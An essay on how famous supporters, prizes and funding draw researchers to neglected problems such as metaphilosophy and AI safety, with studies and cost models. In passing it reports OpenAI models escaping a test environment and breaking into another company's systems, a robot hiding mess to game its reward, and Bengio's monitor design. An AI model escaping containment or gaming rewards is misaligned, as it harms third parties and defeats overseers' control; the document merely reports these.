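A prominent person can also keep researchers away. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to research topics after 452 leading life scientists died early between 1975 and 2003. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

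After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by roughly 5%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere, and the growth came only from papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield. Many of the papers were important, and the number by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

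Few of the stars were well placed to block rivals' grants and papers. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH's grant review panels, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with an above-median number of citations, compared with 4% for the less cited stars. Former collaborators may also have kept people out, since newcomers were less common where those collaborators sat on grant panels or wrote many journal editorials. These comparisons between types of star are only correlations.

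The newcomers wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of papers they would have written elsewhere, and did not publish more overall. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside the life sciences, and they expect that the stars did more good than harm over their careers.

The first prominent supporter of a neglected problem probably does little harm by scaring off potential rivals, because there are few of them. The fall in collaborators' output is more relevant at that stage, because it suggests how much work depends on one person. The risk of deterring outsiders comes later, if the topic grows around its founder and they conclude that the founder has already settled the interesting questions.

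### Hawking, Musk and Russell

Three famous people warned about advanced AI in 2014, and each had a different sort of influence. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race, and newspapers around the world repeated the warning. But he did not work on AI, so a computer scientist who wanted to study the problem would still have needed to find a supervisor and a salary elsewhere.

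Elon Musk also made headlines, and his gift to the Future of Life Institute then paid for research. Stuart Russell was less well known to the public, but he had co-written the standard textbook on AI. When he said that the field should study how to keep its systems under control, researchers couldn't dismiss him as someone who didn't understand the technology. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where doctoral students could work on alignment under a supervisor whom other AI departments respected. Alexander Turner, who won two of the AI Alignment Prizes, had been an intern there.

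Research clearly followed from Musk's money and Russell's centre. The effect of Hawking's interviews is harder to trace. They may have helped persuade donors or students, but nobody has counted how many. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, influenced many of the same people, including Musk.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most of them were not yet famous, but their employers were. The paper described five ways for an AI system to cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as its main example:

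- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It covers up a mess instead of removing it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It needs guidance on what to throw away, but people can't check every decision.
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket.
- It learns habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

A student could turn any of these into an experiment with ordinary machine learning methods, without first accepting an argument about human extinction. The following year, researchers at DeepMind published small test environments for several of the same problems. Turner's first prize-winning work was about how a robot could avoid side effects such as breaking the vase.

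This paper did lead to research, but not only because of its authors' affiliations. It also explained the problems clearly and showed how to start on them. The standards study suggests that an equally clear paper from an unknown group might have found fewer readers. A vague appeal from the same laboratories would have given readers little to work on.

Two of the paper's authors later led organisations that work on AI safety. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, links to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as some of his early work on the risks of AI. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, was writing about alignment before the paper came out.

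Metaphilosophy has no equivalent paper. To write one, someone would have to choose a few of Dai's questions and describe each so that a philosopher or computer scientist could begin work on it within a week. If that person had a position at a respected philosophy department or AI company, the paper would probably draw more researchers to the topic than Dai's fame does.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Both began warning publicly about the dangers of AI in 2023, but then did very different things.

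Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and gave many interviews. He was 75 and did not start a research group on AI safety. Later that month, he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The warnings now came from people who had helped invent the technology, so politicians and journalists could no longer treat them as the fears of outsiders. The warnings probably also made the subject more respectable for younger researchers, although that is hard to measure.

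Governments responded to concern about AI that year. The British government held an international summit in November and set up the institute that later launched the Alignment Project, so some of the policy interest eventually led to research grants. But ChatGPT had come out only months before Hinton's departure, and its success alone might have worried ministers enough to act. In McAleese's counts, non-technical staff grew much faster than technical staff between 2022 and 2025, which fits the idea that the publicity did more for policy than for research.

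Bengio changed his own research by launching LawZero in 2025, with about $30 million in donations, to develop what he calls a Scientist AI. He wants a system that only explains the world and estimates how likely statements are to be true, whereas most companies are trying to build agents that pursue goals. A Scientist AI could check an action proposed by another AI system and block it if the probability of harm is too high.

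At LawZero, the link between a prominent person and new research is easy to see, because Bengio is doing the research and hiring people to help. Working with him also lowers the risk for them. A young researcher who spends three years on an unusual design and fails will still have worked with one of the most cited scientists in the world. The drawbacks are that Bengio and his staff give up other work, and that LawZero mainly studies one person's idea.

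### AI welfare

AI welfare, part of the study of digital minds, is the closest of these cases to metaphilosophy. A few years ago it had almost no researchers.

The question of AI sentience first drew worldwide public attention in June 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him, so his example would not have encouraged academics who were considering the subject.

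David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, discussed Lemoine's claim in a 2023 paper on whether a large language model could be conscious. He thought the models of the time were unlikely to be conscious, but took seriously the possibility that their successors would be. Chalmers got much less press than Lemoine, but philosophers writing on the question can now cite him, which makes it easier to get their work past a sceptical reviewer.

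In November 2024, Chalmers, Jeff Sebo, Robert Long and seven others published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argued there was a realistic chance that some AI systems would be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future, and advised companies to start assessing their models for signs of both. Sebo directs a centre at New York University that studies the minds of animals and AI systems, and Long runs the research organisation Eleos AI. Another co-author, Kyle Fish, had joined Anthropic that year to work on model welfare. Anthropic announced a research programme on the subject in 2025 and began publishing welfare assessments of its models. Longview's call for work on digital minds followed the same year.

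This looks like a real increase in research, and the group provided all five kinds of help. Chalmers vouched for the topic, while Sebo and Long had institutions that could hold workshops and hire people. Rapidly improving chatbots also made the question feel more urgent, so research on it would probably have grown without the group, though perhaps later and with less care.

It seems especially important that Chalmers was famous for work on the topic itself. He had spent decades on consciousness, so his opinion mattered to the people who would do the work. This case makes Saad's hope that senior philosophers would help to automate philosophy look more reasonable. Dai might achieve more by persuading one such philosopher to hold a workshop than by giving a dozen interviews about cryptocurrency.

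### The calls to pace AI development in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this progress deliberately.

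The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 people signed the call, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic and OpenAI both responded favourably. The timing helped, because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

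John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement creates common knowledge. Many employees may have worried privately without knowing how many colleagues felt the same way. After more than a thousand people sign, everyone knows that the worry is widespread and that their colleagues know it too. This makes it safer for a junior employee to raise the subject or ask to work on it.

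Some policy research followed almost immediately. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed the statement's claims, then made detailed proposals with several colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. One of the paper's seven areas is faster development of verification technology, which would let countries or companies that don't trust each other check that everyone is keeping to an agreement. The group was still unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. The statement clearly prompted this analysis, although a think tank that works on technology policy might have taken up the subject anyway.

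Verification is also the area where Delaney saw the best case for a prize. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) described a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. It appeared only about three weeks after the statement, so it is poor evidence that the statement prompted the engineers' work. The statement may have made editors more interested in people already doing such work.

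In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

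The access could make new research possible, even though it comes without a research grant. Evaluators would see how companies train their models as well as the finished products. Amodei can offer this access because he runs an AI company, rather than because he is famous.

So far, most of the attention has gone to politics. Amodei's follow-up essay in November set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. After that month's elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* discussed what Congress could pass despite President Trump's opposition to pacing. It cited polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Because public support is already so high, another famous supporter would probably add little, but someone still has to invent reliable ways to verify an agreement.

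It is too early to conclude that no research will follow. Even the Alignment Project, which had funding from the start, did not announce its first awards until the year after its launch.

### Risks of relying on a name

A famous person's mistakes can spread as widely as their insights. In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists, and he has since said he was wrong about the timing. Anyone who chose a career based on that prediction had reason to regret it.

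One defence of relying on prominent people is that names are useful on average, as Simcoe and Waguespack found, and that people with too much to read need some way to choose. This defence is strongest when the person speaks about their own subject. Hinton, for example, knew much more about neural networks than about radiologists' daily work. A prominent supporter can also make a smaller claim that is less likely to be wrong, such as that a question deserves ten more researchers.

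A topic can also become identified with one person or camp. Amodei writes that when Anthropic warns about risks, people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or trying to control its own regulators. Someone who distrusts the company may avoid a research question because its chief executive has promoted it. Metaphilosophy already has this problem on a small scale, since few people in AI safety would bring it up without mentioning Dai.

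Recruiting supporters who disagree with each other helps. The July statement had signatories from rival companies, and The Decoder reports that they held quite different views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

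In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the approach of the open letter's organisers. He thought they had won broad support by asking only for preparation, avoiding words such as "pause", and not spelling out the worst dangers. This approach works well for a petition, but researchers need more precision, because two people who agree only that "AI should be good at philosophy" may have nothing to work on together.

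Finally, followers may adopt a famous person's conclusions without learning the reasons for them. If 50 newcomers repeat Dai's view that philosophical competence is a major problem for AI, 51 people will seem to have reached that conclusion independently, although only Dai has worked through the reasoning. The newcomers will also have trouble noticing when new evidence undermines the view.

One answer is that most people start by trusting someone and can examine the arguments once they have begun to work. But newcomers who owe their position to the founder may be slow to disagree. Dai could ask each new person to write down what they think the problem is, and whether it matters, before they read his essays. This would take him little effort, and the answers that differed most from his own would probably be the most useful.

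## What paying for attention signals, and what awards do to a topic

When someone pays for work on a problem, other people learn that the problem exists, but they may also ask why anyone had to pay. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai gave fear of that reaction as one reason for not starting a prize or grant programme.

### Costly acts as information

The standard theory of such messages comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree, but not how productive the applicant will be. In an example from Macmillan's *Education as a Signal on the Job Market*, a four-year degree brings $125,000 in extra wages, and each year of college costs productive people $25,000 and less productive people $50,000. The degree therefore costs the first group $100,000 and the second $200,000, so only productive people get one. Employers can then rely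 on the degree as a sign of productivity even if the students learned nothing useful. Autor points out in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that this information may be worth less to society than it costs.

The signal works because it is harder for one group to send than for the other. A $20,000 prize, by contrast, would cost Dai the same amount whether or not metaphilosophy matters. Offering it would still show that he is sincere, since someone who privately doubted the topic would probably keep the money. But sincere people are often wrong, and a $20,000 prize is weaker evidence of sincerity when it comes from a billionaire than when it comes from someone with modest savings.

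### Two readings of the same prize

Suppose people think there is a 0.3 chance that a problem matters before they hear that a sponsor is paying for work on it. By Bayes' rule, the chance afterwards should be

0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

Here a is the chance that a sponsor would pay if the problem mattered, and b is the chance if it didn't. The table gives invented values for two audiences.

| | First audience | Second audience |
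|---|---|---|
| Chance of payment if the problem matters (a) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of payment if it doesn't (b) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the problem matters, before | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the problem matters, after | 0.46 | 0.13 |

The first audience thinks that people rarely spend their own money on a problem without examining it carefully. The second thinks that important problems attract supporters without payment, so sponsors mostly pay to promote problems that didn't attract any. Both reason correctly from what they believe about sponsors. Someone who gives the two views equal weight shouldn't change their mind, because a and b then both average 0.25.

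How much harm the second reading does depends on what people would have done without the prize. Suppose researchers will look into a problem only if they think it has at least a 0.4 chance of mattering, so that neither audience would look without the prize. The prize then persuades the first audience to look and does no harm with the second, which wouldn't have looked anyway. If a 0.2 chance is enough, both audiences would look into the problem once they heard of it, but learning about the payment discourages the second.

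Dai's topic seems closer to the first case, since it had so few researchers to lose. His fear would be more serious for a topic whose arguments were already winning people over. His post gives no example of an idea that was taken less seriously because its author paid for work on it. The AI Alignment Prize encouraged one reader to start working seriously on alignment, although Christiano's reputation may have helped.

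### Changing how people read the payment

A sponsor can add evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of sponsors. Suppose independent judges read the entries and say publicly whether the problem deserves more work. If they would say yes with probability 0.6 when the problem matters and 0.2 when it doesn't, a yes triples the odds that it matters. The first audience's odds rise from 6:7 to 18:7, a probability of about 0.72. The second audience's odds rise from 1:7 to 3:7, which returns it to its starting probability of 0.3.

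The judges' approval is informative only if they might have withheld it. A panel of the sponsor's admirers would probably approve regardless of merit, and an outsider who knows that should ignore their approval. Judges make their praise more believable when they also publish their reservations, as those in the wisdom and philosophy competition did.

Co-funders help for a similar reason. The second audience suspects that the sponsor couldn't persuade anyone, and a contribution from someone with no stake in the idea is direct evidence against that. A sceptical foundation's $5,000 might do more for the topic's reputation than another $50,000 from the sponsor. The contribution would do less if it came from a friend of the sponsor or from one of the few donors who already fund most AI safety research.

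The sponsor could also pay for criticism. This comes closest to Spence's model, because good critics do more damage to a weak idea, so a sponsor who knew the idea was weak would have more to lose from the offer. For metaphilosophy, Leahy's objection that the concept is too broad to be useful would be a good place to start. The sponsor should publish a reply alongside each winning criticism, since some readers of the sceptical entries that won Open Philanthropy prizes thought the funder itself had changed its mind.

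### Who pays

People also judge a payment by where the money comes from. This increasingly matters for employees of AI companies, some of whom have become rich enough to fund research on a large scale. An employee might pay for safety work because it matters, or because it makes the company look responsible. The second motive applies whether or not the problem is important, so the payment is weaker evidence that the problem matters. Researchers who accept the money also risk looking dependent on the industry they study.

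Delaney thinks this risk is greatest with money from company leaders. He suggests that employees endow a major prize with clear criteria and leave the decisions to independent outside judges. He expects this to reduce the damage to reputations but not eliminate it. The donors couldn't reward their friends or punish their critics, but they would still choose the subject. A prize for making chatbots refuse harmful requests could have independent judges and still divert attention from problems that are more awkward for the companies. Letting the judges choose the subject and write the criteria would help.

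A metaphilosophy prize could not have such clear criteria, so it would rely almost entirely on the reputation of its judges. Delaney half-jokingly proposes a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award". It would certainly get attention, but naming a prize after two chief executives would remind everyone where the money came from.

Delaney also gives these donors a financial reason to prefer prizes. If their investments grow quickly, paying for results later could be worth more than twice as much as paying for grants now. A reader of his post objected that this holds only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year. But few researchers can invest like an early employee of an AI company, so Delaney's argument partly holds.

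A donor with a bad reputation is a harder problem, because independent judges don't change the source of the money. Outsiders may conclude that the researchers are careless about who they deal with, or associate the topic with the donor's misconduct. Checking the donor in advance doesn't fully solve this, since the founders of FTX lost their reputations only two months after the Future Fund announced its prizes. Having several unrelated donors at least keeps the topic from becoming known mainly for one donor's scandal.

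A prize's reputation can also become independent of its donor's. Alfred Nobel made much of his fortune from explosives, and hardly anyone holds that against a physicist who wins his prize. According to *Status Spillovers* (Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, 2018), Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist who studied Nobel laureates, argued that early winners such as Planck, Einstein and Bohr lent the Nobel their own prestige by accepting it, and that the prize later raised the standing of other scientists.

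### Do topics grow after a prize?

The Nobel is a recognition award, which rewards finished work and sets no task in advance. Zuckerman thought scientists might conclude from such an award either that the topic offers good prospects or that someone has already done the best work on it and they should move on.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They then matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown almost identically in each of the ten years before the prize, using six measures that included the number of papers, citations, newcomers and highly cited scientists.

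To compare the topics after the prize, they calculated

Δ = log Y − log Y*

where Y is the figure for the prizewinning topic and Y* is the average for its five matches. Ten years after the prize, Δ for the number of papers was about 0.335. Since e^0.335 is about 1.40, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers a year than their matches. They also had 37% more newcomers and 47% more scientists from the most cited 5% of their discipline. Nearly half of the newcomers were at the start of their careers. The gap began to open in the year after the prize.

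These are averages, and many topics had no visible benefit. About 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Growth was greater after prizes for recent work and prizes limited to one discipline. Prize money was associated with only a 1.9% increase in the growth of citations, compared with 5.3% for limiting a prize to one discipline.

Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused the growth. Committees choose winners deliberately and may see promise that ten years of a topic's publication counts don't show. If a laboratory makes a breakthrough shortly before the award, other scientists will probably follow even without the prize. Research grants are a less likely explanation for the growth. Among the 2,853 prizewinning topics that received NIH funding, funding before the prize was no higher than for similar topics, and it did not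 increase afterwards.

The results may also be a poor guide to very small fields. Every topic in the sample had someone with at least ten papers on it, and every prize was well known enough to appear on Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that winners tend to move to new topics. One such move would take away an eighth of the researchers in a field of eight, while a field of thousands could easily absorb it.

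### What happens to the winner's neighbours

Reschke and colleagues examined a narrower question: whether a prize draws attention towards or away from other people's work near the winner's. They studied 393 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American funder of biomedical research, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is among the highest honours for mid-career life scientists in America.

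They started with the papers that the winners had published in the two years before their appointments. They then used an algorithm from the medical database PubMed to find 23,336 articles on similar subjects, and compared each with an article on an unrelated subject from the same issue of the same journal. All these articles came out before the appointment, so their authors couldn't have written them in response to it.

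Reschke and colleagues found that citations to the two groups followed almost the same trend before the appointments. Afterwards, the neighbouring articles received about 7% fewer citations a year than the comparison predicted, and they never recovered. The loss was concentrated among articles closest to the winner's work. Articles at least seven years old showed no loss, and neither did articles by the winner's previous collaborators.

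The winners don't seem to have taken these citations for themselves. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014), a study of the same award, found only a small, brief increase in citations to the winners' earlier papers. Reschke and colleagues suggest that other scientists see the area as belonging to the winner and avoid it. Citations from papers on closely related subjects fell by about 21%, compared with 5% for citations from elsewhere. Another possible cause is that HHMI also funds its investigators' research, since a well-funded laboratory may discourage competitors in a way that a medal alone would not.

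The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Jin and colleagues counted new papers and people across a whole topic, while Reschke and colleagues counted citations to existing papers on almost the same question as the winner's. Newcomers may enter the topic and cite the winner, but work on questions slightly further from the winner's. Reschke and colleagues have the stronger evidence of cause and effect, given the similar trends before the award, but Jin and colleagues measured something closer to what a funder of a neglected problem wants, which is more people working on it.

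In the 20 to 30% of fields with the fewest citations or the least prestigious journals, however, neighbouring articles gained citations from the award. When scientists aren't sure that a field is worthwhile, an award to one of its members seems to reassure them about the rest. A neglected problem would almost certainly belong to this group, so an early award is more likely to help the winner's few colleagues than to harm them. As the field becomes established, the organisers could reduce the risk of harm by honouring several competing approaches.

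### A Nobel prize for AI safety

Austin, the commenter who thought prizes were good at revealing talent, also proposed a yearly "Nobel prize for ai safety" in his reply to Delaney. A trusted panel would choose the year's best work in areas such as technical research, policy and field-building. He thought prestige would be the main reward, though the organisers could add some money. He hoped the award would make AI safety more legible to outsiders, and mentioned that winning or judging prizes can help people get visas.

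Chris Leong, who had won a prize in the wisdom and philosophy competition, replied that "money can help bootstrap prestige". An unknown award has no prestige to offer its first winners, but journalists will write about a large cheque and busy experts may agree to judge who gets it. Zuckerman's account of the Nobel suggests that the first winners matter too. If the panel honours researchers whom other scientists already admire, the award gains some of their standing. But such people rarely work on neglected problems. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* also reports Zuckerman's observation that people who win one prize often go on to win others, so a new award could easily go to people who already have plenty of honours.

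A yearly award just for metaphilosophy or agent foundations would soon run out of new winners, since a field with eight researchers could see them all honoured within eight years. A broader AI safety award with one category for neglected questions seems more practical. Delaney doubts that even a general annual prize is the best use of expert judges' time, since judging is subjective and takes a lot of work.

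An annual panel must also judge work before anyone knows what came of it. Another reader of Delaney's post proposed a Rolling Hindsight prize as a remedy. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would decide who had done most to make things go well that year, the first jury one year later and the last ten years later. Each decision would carry a $10 million prize, for a total of $1 billion across 100 decisions. Payments would begin in the second year, peak at $100 million in the eleventh and end in the twentieth.

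The same idea works on a small budget. Judging each of three years' work after one, two and three years would require nine awards, which would cost $45,000 at $5,000 each. An essay that nobody understood when it came out would have three chances to win, which is particularly useful for an illegible problem. The reader who proposed the idea acknowledged that its success would depend on finding good juries.

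### When money weakens existing interest

Many people work on neglected problems because they care about them, so a sponsor should ask whether money could reduce that interest. In the best-known warning from economics, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question quiz. Everyone received 60 shekels for taking part, and three of the four groups of 40 also received a payment for each correct answer.

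| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

The smallest payment produced worse results than no payment, while the larger ones produced better results. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 working paper also describes an experiment in which pairs of high-school students collected money for charity, and it found no improvement from paying them at either of two rates. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, those who could keep 1% of what they raised collected 154, and those who could keep 10% collected 219.

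Gneezy and Rustichini think that any payment makes people see the task as a job, and that they then notice how badly it pays. But the evidence that small payments do harm is fairly weak. In both experiments, a difference at least as large as the one between no payment and the smallest payment would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. Much of the difference came from people who hardly tried. Without the students who answered fewer than 16 questions correctly, the unpaid group averaged 33.1 and the lowest-paid group 30.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

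A prize also differs from a payment for each answer because it offers a small chance of a larger sum and some recognition. Jin and colleagues found that topics grew slightly more after prizes with money, so there is no sign that the money put people off. But a sponsor who offers $100 for an essay that takes a week might do better to offer only careful comments and publication. Sponsors may not expect this. When Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students whether to pay a partner the 0.1 shekel per answer out of their own earnings, 46 chose to do so.

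In a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci, students who had been paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them than students who had not. In their review of such research, Gneezy and Rustichini report that praise had the opposite effect, and that a reward did no harm if people learned about it only after finishing the task. Critics objected that most of these experiments gave a reward only once, so they are weak evidence about people who are paid repeatedly over many years. Gneezy also warns, in *When and Why Incentives (Don’t) Work to Modify Behavior*, that an incentive can work while it lasts but leave people less interested after it ends.

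If these findings apply to research, an unannounced award for finished work is the safest way to give money to people who already care about a problem. For example, Dai could send $2,000 to someone who wrote a good essay on metaphilosophy and explain publicly what he learned from it. If he did this every year, people would start to expect it, and the award would gradually become an ordinary prize.

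## Whether the attention added research, and at what cost

To judge any prize, grant or endorsement, a sponsor has to estimate how much useful additional work it caused, including later work by people who stay with the topic, and then subtract the work that other topics lost. For a contest, the net number of added hours is

N(hua + sL) − D − J

where

- N is the number of entrants, and h is the hours each one spends;
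- u is the share of those hours that produces something useful;
- a is the share of the useful hours that would not have gone to the topic anyway;
- s is the share of entrants who stay because of the contest, and L is the useful hours each of them adds later;
- D is the work lost on other topics;
- J is the research time that organisers and judges give up.

### A small contest

Few entrants report their hours, but Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 on the ELK contest. Halfway through, he understood the problem but didn't expect to win anything. Much of the work felt like leisure and he could do it away from a computer, so it probably took little time from his job.

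Suppose 40 people each spend 25 hours on a contest with $10,000 in prizes. The other numbers in this example are invented. A fifth of those 1,000 hours produces useful work, and half of that work would have happened anyway, which leaves 100 hours. One entrant stays with the topic and adds 500 hours over two years. A third of all this time would otherwise have gone to equally important safety topics. The organisers spend 60 hours on rules, publicity and feedback, plus an hour reading each entry.

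| | One entrant stays | Nobody stays |
|---|---|---|
| Added work on entries | 100 | 100 |
| Later work | 500 | 0 |
| Work lost on other topics | −200 | −33 |
| Organisers' and judges' time | −100 | −100 |
| Net hours | 300 | −33 |

If one person stays, each net hour of research costs about $33. If nobody stays, the sponsor pays $10,000 and AI safety ends up with slightly less research than before.

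This assumes the organisers and judges are researchers. If the sponsor pays outsiders $50 an hour for the same work, their time counts towards the budget instead of J. The contest then costs $15,000, or about $38 per net hour if one person stays and $225 if nobody does.

Keeping one more person would add 500 hours to the second row, while ten more entrants of the same quality would add only 25 to the first. A small sponsor should therefore probably spend less effort on publicity and more on contacting promising entrants afterwards. Two years of later work is a reasonable assumption, since the scientists in Myers's study took four to five years to gradually return to their old interests.

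### A billion-dollar prize

In 2022, Rethink Priorities made a similar estimate for an alignment prize of up to $1 billion. It started from the Millennium Prizes, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000 for solutions to seven famous problems. The prize organisation Superlinear had estimated that people had spent a million hours on one of them, P versus NP. Rethink Priorities multiplied this by seven to get 7 million hours, which it spread over roughly 20 years.

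In the middle case, an alignment prize would be a fortieth as attractive as the Millennium Prizes and would draw 175,000 hours of work, about half of what those prizes attract in a year. The author estimated that about 3.1 million hours had ever been spent on AI safety, so the prize would add between 5 and 6%. In the optimistic case, to which the author gave a 5% chance, the prize would be a quarter as attractive and draw 1.75 million hours.

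If V is the size of the prize and f is its attractiveness compared with the Millennium Prizes, the cost per hour is V/(7,000,000f).

| | f = 1/40 | f = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion prize | $5,700 | $570 |
| $100 million prize, same hours | $570 | $57 |
| $100 million prize, 80% of the hours | $710 | $71 |

The result depends almost entirely on f, for which there was no data. The author also guessed that a $100 million prize would attract nearly as many submissions as a $1 billion one. If so, the extra $900 million would buy very little research.

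The formula also divides the whole prize by the hours worked, although the sponsor pays only if someone succeeds. If a $100 million prize had a 10% chance of being won, its expected cost in the middle case would be $57 an hour instead of $570. The investigation points out that the hourly rate would hardly matter if someone solved a problem worth $1 billion, but it also warns that an expensive prize that nobody wins could damage the field's reputation.

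The author came to doubt the comparison. Oliver Zhang, whom the author had consulted, pointed out that the Millennium Prizes have great prestige among academics. The prizes also concern problems that mathematicians already cared about. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Problems*, the institute's board looked for "important classic questions that have resisted solution for many years". *Fermi estimate of the week*, an amateur's guess on a physics forum, puts the time spent on one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, at about 5 million hours since 1859. About 2.3 million of those hours came before 1951, half a century before the prize existed.

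The Clay Institute set aside $7 million for its prizes. If they had caused all 7 million hours of work, the institute would have paid some of the world's best mathematicians at most $1 an hour, so most of that work must have had other causes. An unfamiliar alignment problem would not start with as much interest from researchers.

The author suggested starting from existing alignment prizes instead. If each of the 197 ELK proposals took 25 hours, entrants worked about 4,900 hours for $274,000, or $56 an hour. The true cost per hour was probably higher, because some people submitted several proposals and Karnofsky's time estimate covers more than one. The total also includes any hours that weren't useful or would have been worked anyway.

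### Models of competitions, workshops and student programmes

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published more detailed models, which measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist deliberately misleading inputs.

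For each participant, the models add up the following product over 60 years:

research time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI

They then subtract the total expected without the programme. They count a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. They value research 20% less for each year it is delayed, because early work can influence how a young field grows.

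The table combines these results with those in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses the same method. The last column is cost divided by benefit.

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Cost per research year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
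| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| One year's funding for a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Five years' funding for a talented PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | $210,000 |

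Taken at face value, the estimated cost of research produced by a conference social is less than two cents an hour. A reader who examined the code was surprised by the figure of about half a research year added per attendee, and asked where it came from. The event cost about $15 a head, so even a tiny assumed change in what people study makes it look very cost-effective. The social also can't grow much, because only so many people will come.

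The assumptions about relevance matter most. The Center considered research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. It assumed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students in the competition already worked on trojans, and that 2% of their research would move to the subject afterwards, raising the average relevance of their research from 5.05 to 5.15. The Center got such figures by asking people who knew the programmes, and admitted that this was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". Two plausible sets of guesses could give results that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

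Another assumption in the models is that the funded scientist, who has ten times average ability, stops working on trojans when the money ends, whereas a conference attendee's small change in direction can last for decades. If the scientist stayed for two more years without further funding, the benefit would rise to about 205 research years, at about the same cost per research year as the competition.

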